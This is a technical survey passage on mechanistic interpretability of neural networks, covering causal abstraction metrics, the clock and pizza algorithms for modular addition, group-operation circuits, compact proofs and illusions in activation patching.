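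In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended the idea beyond neural networks. They assembled ten systems that have an accepted simpler description, and wrote the map between each system and its description by hand. The systems include a gas of simulated particles, described by the ideal gas law, an adder made of logic gates, a population of predators and prey, a transformer compiled with Tracr, and the 6502 processor again. They also made faulty versions by changing the system, the description or the map, and tested how well more than thirty measures of explanation quality distinguished the correct versions from the faulty ones.

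Only measures based on causal abstraction did so reliably. Comparing outputs, measuring sensitivity to inputs and training probes all failed to give consistent results. The best performer was a new measure called the causal abstraction error. In the notation of exact transformations, where $L$ is the detailed system and $H$ the simpler description, it is roughly

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),\ \tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))\big)\Big]$$

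This is the average difference between the results of the two routes in the exact definition. Unlike interchange-intervention accuracy, it can compare intermediate variables as well as the final output, and it disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, disturbing them should change nothing.

### Errors planted in the explanations

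Six smaller tests show the effect of these differences. In each, Méloux and colleagues paired a system with a wrong explanation that is hard to tell from the right one by ordinary observation. The causal abstraction error detected all six wrong explanations, while interchange-intervention accuracy detected two.

One test involves a hidden backup path. According to the explanation, $X$ determines $M$, which determines $Y$, and two other variables, $a$ and $b$, are irrelevant. In the faulty version of the system, $Y$ is 1 if $M$ is 1 or if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. Both are normally 0, so the backup path has no effect and no experiment on $X$ or $M$ reveals it, but disturbing $a$ and $b$ independently does. Whether the explanation should fail the test depends on its purpose. It describes the system's normal behaviour correctly, but it would mislead someone who wanted to predict what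 the system might do if other parts changed.

In another test, the system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$, while the wrong explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Both give $z = 2x + 3$. They also agree on $z$ when $m$ is replaced with its value from a run on a different input, so interchange-intervention accuracy does not reveal the mistake. The causal abstraction error reveals it because the two values of $m$, $2x$ and $3x$, are different.

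It is debatable whether this counts as a failure of interchange-intervention accuracy. If the alignment map multiplied the system's $m$ by 1.5, the supposedly wrong explanation would match the system at every step. The explanation is wrong only because the researchers had fixed a map that sets the system's $m$ equal to the explanation's $m$. Fixing the map is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a trained network the scale isn't given in advance, and a search for an alignment map would be free to choose it.

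The study also measured how many interventions are needed to detect a faulty explanation. For most systems, about 30 were enough. In a further experiment with Tracr, the transformers had to compute each token's rank in a sequence, and the wrong explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest. This happens in about one in $\ell$ sequences of length $\ell$, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to $\ell$. This number therefore depended on how rare the failure was, not on the size of the transformer. By the same reasoning, an explanation that fails on one input in a thousand would need roughly 3,000 random trials for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

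### From planted algorithms to trained models

The systems in this benchmark test less of an explanation's internal detail than their variety suggests. For the compiled transformer, the simpler description has variables only for the tokens and their ranks, which are the network's inputs and outputs, so a good score is not evidence about the steps in between. For the 6502, the two levels share registers, and the test compares their contents after single instructions. Individual transistors and gates are never variables, so the results do not show that the measure could recover the hierarchy that Jonas and Kording were looking for. In most of the ten systems, the explanation also left out no variables that the new measure could disturb, so these systems did not test the part of the measure that mattered most in the backup-path test.

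More importantly, the researchers gave each measure the right description and map, whereas someone studying a language model has to find both. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure evaluates a proposed map but doesn't prevent anyone from designing an elaborate one that passes, so it doesn't remove the problem that Sutter and colleagues proved.

Compiled transformers are also simpler to interpret than most trained networks. Tracr compiles a human-readable program and encodes its values so that researchers can recover them exactly, whereas trained networks often mix several concepts in one neuron and may have several routes to the same answer. Networks like those in InterpBench are more natural in this respect, but they are trained with the same kind of intervention that researchers later use to test explanations. This gives methods based on those interventions an advantage they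 would not have on a model trained only to predict text. Even a planted algorithm may not be the only one that fits. When Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow one of two algorithms, flexible maps fitted the other almost equally well.

A method's failure on planted algorithms is more informative than its success. If a method misses an algorithm in a compiled transformer, or accepts a description that the programmer knows to be false, there is little reason to trust it on GPT-2. Success shows that the method can recognise a clean algorithm when there is one, but planted examples cannot show whether a language model contains any algorithm that clean.

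## Small networks decoded from their weights

Some networks learn a clean algorithm without anyone building it in. The best-studied ones perform modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The task has an exact mathematical description and few enough inputs for a researcher to test the network on all of them.

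Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign, and it gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Such networks show a pattern called grokking, in which they quickly memorise the training pairs but fail on the rest, and then much later answer almost all the other pairs correctly. In this case, that happened after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues tried to work out the trained network's method from its weights.

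### Adding with angles

They found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The network represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of the angles $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$. The attention heads and the MLP block then combine these, as in school trigonometry, into the sine and cosine of the total angle, $w_k(a+b)$:

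$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b + \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b$$

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

The last matrices give each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 equals 2. At frequency 1, each unit is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the angle for 2. The candidate answers score as follows.

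| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer outscores the closest wrong answer by 0.38 with the first frequency alone and by 1.60 with both, because different wrong answers score close to the right one at each frequency. With a modulus of 113, any single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

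The first evidence for this account is that the matrix that turns MLP activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine wave for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting them leaves less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. As the account predicts, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explain more than 90% of the variance in the activations that these patterns pick up. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers replaced the real logits with this sum, the network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises, fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the part of the logits that the sum leaves out seems to be mostly noise.

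Ablations supported this explanation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten patterns' directions from the MLP activations, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training, by measuring how well earlier versions of the network performed with only the five frequencies and without them. The network developed the angle method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while it still performed poorly on unseen pairs. Its performance on those pairs improved suddenly afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

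Nanda and colleagues described the MLP block's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock algorithm and found that similar networks often use a different one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention weights, so it could only add the two numbers' vectors together before the MLP block. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles. But the clock algorithm multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$, which is easy with ordinary attention but not with constant attention.

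The network with constant attention works with the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, although some lie on opposite sides of it. Doubling the midpoint's angle removes this difference, since two opposite directions are half a turn apart and become the same direction when doubled. The network then compares the result with each candidate answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices. The two algorithms produce these logits for each frequency:

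$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It doesn't depend on $c$, so the same candidate scores highest at any frequency where the factor is above zero. The factor does change the margin, however. With a modulus of 7 and frequency 1, the clock gives identical scores for 5 + 4 and 6 + 3. The pizza multiplies those scores by 0.90 for the first pair and by 0.22 for the second, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite on the circle. Using several frequencies helps, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

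Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. The two responses should be the same in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the vectors. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$. It should be low for the pizza algorithm, whose logits depend on that difference.

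| | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The researchers also reduced the constant-attention network's input vectors to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts.

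When the researchers mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to combine both algorithms, and many fitted neither description. By the researchers' criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did.

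The formulas were less decisive for whole networks than for isolated circles. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) fitted both to the complete logits of a pizza network. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula 86%, so anyone judging by the logits alone would have chosen the clock. The researchers traced the clock formula's better fit to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency. This signal supports the right answer most when the two inputs are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm is weakest. The pizza formula fitted better, at 99% compared with 85%, only after the researchers split the effect of ReLU into a linear part and an absolute-value part and looked at the absolute-value part alone.

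Yip and colleagues also explained the step that earlier work had left open. Each neuron responds to the midpoint's direction with its own offset $\phi$, and its effect on the logits has an offset of $2\phi$. The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right] \cos(w_k c + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

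Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve. By adding up these rectangles, the network doubles an angle, turning half the angle of the sum into the whole angle. In the network studied most closely, the neurons' total differed from the exact integral by only 3 to 5% on average.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and 14 is the only number in both sets.

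A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron that follows a wave of a given frequency still groups numbers, because it is active only for those on one part of the circle at that frequency. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbouring numbers an approximate coset. Neurons at several frequencies pick out different groups containing the answer, and together these groups identify it.

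One prediction of the theory, for networks of every type, is that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to the theorem, for a modulus of 59, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores more than 10% below the right one. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight are enough. In trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. First-layer neurons from all three looked alike after rescaling to a common frequency. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks favoured the frequencies that correspond to those cosets.

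McCracken and colleagues compare their result to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of links that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is apt, and it also shows that the abstract account leaves out implementation details. Clock and pizza networks respond differently to 5 + 4 and 6 + 3, and only the more detailed descriptions explain why. In terms of causal abstraction, a network can have correct descriptions at both levels. The abstract description explains why such networks need few frequencies, but it does not refute the finding that they compute the answer in different ways.

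A more general description also rules out fewer possibilities. The researchers had to add waves in $a + b$ to the simple waves in $a$ and $b$ to describe the later neurons in transformers with several layers. They also found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency, while deeper ones use few. They don't know why, and ask whether they and earlier researchers have missed something in what the deeper networks learn.

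The choice of description matters for modular multiplication too. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it seem to use nearly all frequencies at once, with no readable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition. With a modulus of 7, every non-zero number is the remainder of a power of 3. For example, 2 is the remainder of $3^2$, 6 that of $3^3$, and 5 that of $3^5$. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives $3^5$, whose remainder is 5, the same as that of 12. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network's weights show only a few frequencies, and the algorithm is again addition. Because this arrangement comes from the mathematics of the task and was not fitted to the network, the result is much harder to dismiss than one from a flexible alignment map.

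### A dispute about shuffling cards

The integers under modular addition form a group, which is roughly a set with a reversible rule for combining any two elements into a third. Another group is $S_5$, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, combined by doing one shuffle after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer to combine shuffles. They concluded that it represents shuffles $a$ and $b$ as matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

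The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Traces from two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only this part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. The input vectors varied only in the 17 independent directions, out of a possible 120, that belong to these two kinds of matrix.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons test simple facts about the result, such as whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 5. It does if the position where the first shuffle puts that card is the same as the position from which the second shuffle moves a card to position 5. To compare the two positions, a neuron can give each possible position a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtract one number from the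 other. The difference is zero exactly when the positions are the same. ReLU turns negative differences into zero, so other neurons subtract in the opposite order. Twenty-five such facts are more than enough to identify a shuffle.

In 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards, over 99% of the neurons showed at least some of the grouping that this account predicts. Stander and colleagues then tested the account by intervening on the networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a neuron register negative sums as well, lowered the loss. The account based on matrices does not predict this drop. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except the trivial case of multiplying 1 and −1.

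The logit evidence could not settle the dispute. For one of the two kinds of matrix that Chughtai and colleagues found, the trace equals the number of cards a shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. The trace for candidate $c$ is therefore the number of positions in which $c$ agrees with the right answer, minus 1. A network that tests positions one at a time and adds up the results produces the same pattern. Stander and colleagues proved a more general connection of this kind.

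Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. They found that the matrices act on a small set $B$ of vectors by rearranging them, much as the shuffles rearrange cards. In the main example, $B$ contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, $v$ and $v'$, and the pairs together give the candidate $z$ for shuffles $x$ and $y$ the score

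$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{v, v' \in B} v^{\top} \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, v' \; \mathrm{ReLU}\big[u^{\top}(v - v')\big]$$

where $u$ is a fixed vector. If $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$ leaves every card in place, so the product of $v$ and $v'$ is largest when they are the same vector. ReLU is then zero, and these large products do not count against the answer. For a wrong answer, some large products fall on pairs of different vectors and lower the score.

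This account also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the first kind and ten for the second, so a complete circuit requires 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare their account with the one based on cosets. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Someone who understands a network should be able to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy from the weights, without running every input. A good explanation should make the calculation short and the bound close to the true accuracy.

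Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to different degrees. The table gives average results for four of them. Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters left to measure after accepting the explanation.

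| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also treat much smaller numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Also simplify the attention matrices further | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The second proof works because, in this architecture, a network that answers correctly on certain simpler sequences must also answer correctly on mixtures of them. It needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes its most harmful value, which Gross and colleagues describe as a worst-case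 ablation. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter in networks that the simplified versions described more accurately.

For the card-shuffling networks, the account from Wu and colleagues guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in 45 of 100 trained networks. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. Their proof based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network. Their own account gave no useful guarantee for roughly half the networks. Many of these lacked some of the required pairs of vectors, or used a vector $u$ that varied from pair to pair. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so those properties did not distinguish the networks that Wu and colleagues' account fit from those it did not.

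Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions from Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and the results went in the same direction. Although failing those interventions would have counted against an account, passing them gave it only weak support. A compact proof with a tight guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a useless guarantee is weak evidence against one, because the researchers may have translated the explanation into a proof badly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this translation is informal, and here they were translating a rival account.

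*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for scoring any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together. This would help with the problem of flexible alignment maps, because a proof has to include everything the map computes. If a map handled every pair of inputs separately, like the one in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the proof would be no shorter than checking every input. But the method does not guarantee a unique explanation, since two explanations could permit equally short proofs with equally tight bounds. It also scores an explanation only on the property that the proof bounds, so a bound on accuracy might not distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm if both always answer correctly.

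### Comparing two networks without explaining either

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two networks work alike without first knowing how either works. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because listing all such networks is impossible, the test uses variants of each network, made by changing components outside its circuit. It then measures how closely a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant than to the other network only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

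The first test used six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 transformers for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. Transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm scored 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity, which suits a case like the clock and the pizza better than a yes-or-no answer.

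Researchers have also applied the test to language models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes use one circuit to identify the indirect object, and Pythia models of various sizes use another. Congruity scores fit this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion. But models in a family also share training data and general design, which could by themselves make their activations similar. The test also depends on having the right circuit, because changing a component that matters could produce a variant that works differently.

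### Obstacles to decoding larger models

Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to decode a network that solves one task with one circuit. Stander and colleagues could run every input and already had a mathematical description of the possible functions, yet still found the circuits surprising. GPT-2, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, has more than $10^{46}$ possible ten-token inputs. Most language tasks also lack established mathematics of the kind that suggested the right coordinates in earlier cases, such as group theory for shuffles and exponents for multiplication. Researchers have proposed conflicting algorithms even for how pretrained language models do addition.

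Proofs also require a formal definition of good performance. This definition is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers and possible for template sentences about Mary and John, but hard for most of what people ask a language model to do.

Small errors are also a serious problem for these proofs. Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that determine attention. Each simplification was accurate, but they couldn't explain how the remaining errors combine, so the proof had to assume the worst combination. The assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Yip and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in a single MLP block, where they could prove only that the relative error was below 48 to 70%, when it was actually 3 to 5%. In a model with dozens of layers, such worst-case errors could grow with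 every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the real errors stay small. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case, which might work for larger models but would no longer guarantee anything about rare inputs.

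## What interventions on a language model's activations can show

Nobody can yet work out all of a language model's algorithms from its weights, so most explanations rely on interventions. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the conclusions that such experiments support using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung, association, concerns whether A correlates with B. The middle rung, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns whether changing A would have changed B on a particular occasion. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

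The main example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. On the first rung, a researcher finds that the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. On the second rung, the researcher replaces those activations with a chosen value and finds that the refusal rate changes. This supports a claim about the intervention's effect on the prompts tested, but the layer may not be the only mechanism for refusal, and the effect may disappear on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). On the third rung, the researcher takes one prompt on which a jailbreak worked and asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse,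 which gives an answer for that run only.

### Counterfactuals in a system that can be rerun

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". The corresponding claim about medicine would be hard to dispute, because we can't observe how a patient who took a drug and recovered would have fared without it. Pearl's method for such cases has three steps: infer the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out what follows with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues apply it to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", asking what the model would have output if its layer-5 activations had been the ones it computes for "The Colosseum is in". In their view, activation patching carries out only the second step, because the other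 two require a structural model, an account of how all the variables determine one another.

For a neural network, however, the weights are a complete structural model. Once the input is known, an ordinary run has no hidden circumstances left to infer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note that all runs in *Whose Effect Is It?*, a patching study discussed below, are deterministic. If a program picks each token at random, a researcher can save the random numbers and reuse them. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activations in layer 5 therefore answers the counterfactual question correctly. Joshi and colleagues seem to accept at least part of this, since their own scheme for classifying published claims puts patching on a single prompt on the third rung.

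Their claim is much more convincing for counterfactuals about higher-level variables, such as "if the model had recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused". To test this, a researcher has to know which activations represent harmfulness, what values they would have taken, and what else should stay the same. Suppose that every harmful request in the test set is also rude. No swap of activations between these prompts can show which of the two properties the activations carry. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic. Full access therefore lets researchers settle any counterfactual about neurons, but an algorithmic explanation is about variables like harmfulness, and the alignment map between those variables and the activations is still uncertain.

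### A dormant pathway

An intervention can also produce the predicted output by a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a direction in activation space, as distributed alignment search does. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

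$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also holds $x$, but the output does not depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input, although the output would change if it had any other value.

Suppose the network runs on the input 1, and a researcher patches in part of its state from a run on the input 5. With a single direction $d$ of length 1, the formula for distributed alignment search reduces to $h' = h_b + d\,\big(d \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)$, where $h'$ is the patched state, the base state $h_b$ is (1, 0, 1) and the source state $h_s$ is (5, 0, 5). Three different directions give the output 5.

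| Direction patched | New hidden state | Output | Can an input produce this state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | yes |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | no |
| First and second units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | no |
| First and third units equally | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | yes |

The third row shows the illusion. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch turns this difference into a change of 2 in each of the first two units. The second unit then adds 4 to the output. The third unit still holds 1, so the network's normal pathway still carries the old value. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the first two units together represent the input.

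Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences about Mary and John partly by tracking whether the repeated name comes first or second. They used distributed alignment search to look for this information in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The block has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes along them have no effect on the block's output. Patching the direction they found reduced the gap between the two names' logits by 46.7% on average, but patching all of the block's hidden activations made the gap 8% larger. When they removed the direction's disconnected part and patched only the rest, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the gap by 140.7%, enough to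 reverse the model's preference on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar removal.

One could instead say that the MLP block really has two pathways for name position, which normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is mathematically equivalent. They find it implausible because, they argue, nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair of pathways.

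### The reply from the developers of the method

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard the cases as discoveries about distributed representations. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. To show this, they apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides agree carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching the second part alone changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would label the third unit an illusion.

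The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the second part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Patching a direction normally means using a vector of length 1, which gives the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes the discrepancy, including for the suspicious direction in the third row of the table. Because the network outputs a single number, its output weights define only one direction, and patching that direction always transfers the whole output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is fair.

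Their more general point doesn't depend on this calculation. Every input to the toy network puts the hidden state on the line where the first and third units are equal and the second is 0. Patching the third unit alone also moves the state off that line, so a patch can create a state that no input produces and still act through the normal pathway. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the labels are artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the "illusory" and "faithful" directions. They argue that such a rotation would be harder to justify in GPT-2, where it would have to mix activations from different components.

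The two teams also disagree about what counts as success in GPT-2. The direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They point out that a logit gap can shrink by half without changing a single prediction, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three components with effects this large would reliably change the answer. A researcher who relied on interchange-intervention accuracy would probably have discarded this direction. But halving the logit gap is a large effect for one direction in a block that has no such effect as a whole, and it could easily mislead anyone who ranks components by their effect on logits.

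Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall, is weaker evidence because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair only makes the model return the source's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

### Patches that do more than the whole state

In GPT-2's MLP block, patching one direction had a larger effect than patching everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this is common and explain why. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations at some location, and let $w$ be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each activation. To a first approximation, patching a direction $d$ has the effect

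$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

and patching the whole state has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. For any set of perpendicular directions that covers the space, the separate effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest effect that a single direction can have is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert)$, where the double bars stand for length.

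In two dimensions, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, the output does not depend on the only component that changed, so patching the whole state has no effect. Patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is the same illusion. In the toy network from Makelov and colleagues, patching along the best direction would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, even though the source input is only 5.

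Distributed alignment search usually selects a direction for how much it raises the probability of the desired answer, so it tends to find these halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it at 18,221 locations in six small language models, on tasks such as grammatical agreement and sentiment. At 16,489 of them, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. When one model read a film review containing "I cherished it", patching the learned direction at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 86% of the shift in the answer that changing the whole input did, while patching the whole state there produced about 10%. Most of the extra effect came from later heads attending more to that word. When all later attention patterns were frozen, the direction's effect fell from 86% to 9%.

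When the researchers changed only the training objective, so that the method tried to match the effect of the whole state instead of maximizing the effect, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole state next to any learned effect. If the whole state has no effect, even when patched together with another part of the sentence, a successful learned patch should not count as evidence that the network uses that location. They also recommend freezing attention to see how much of an effect depends on it.

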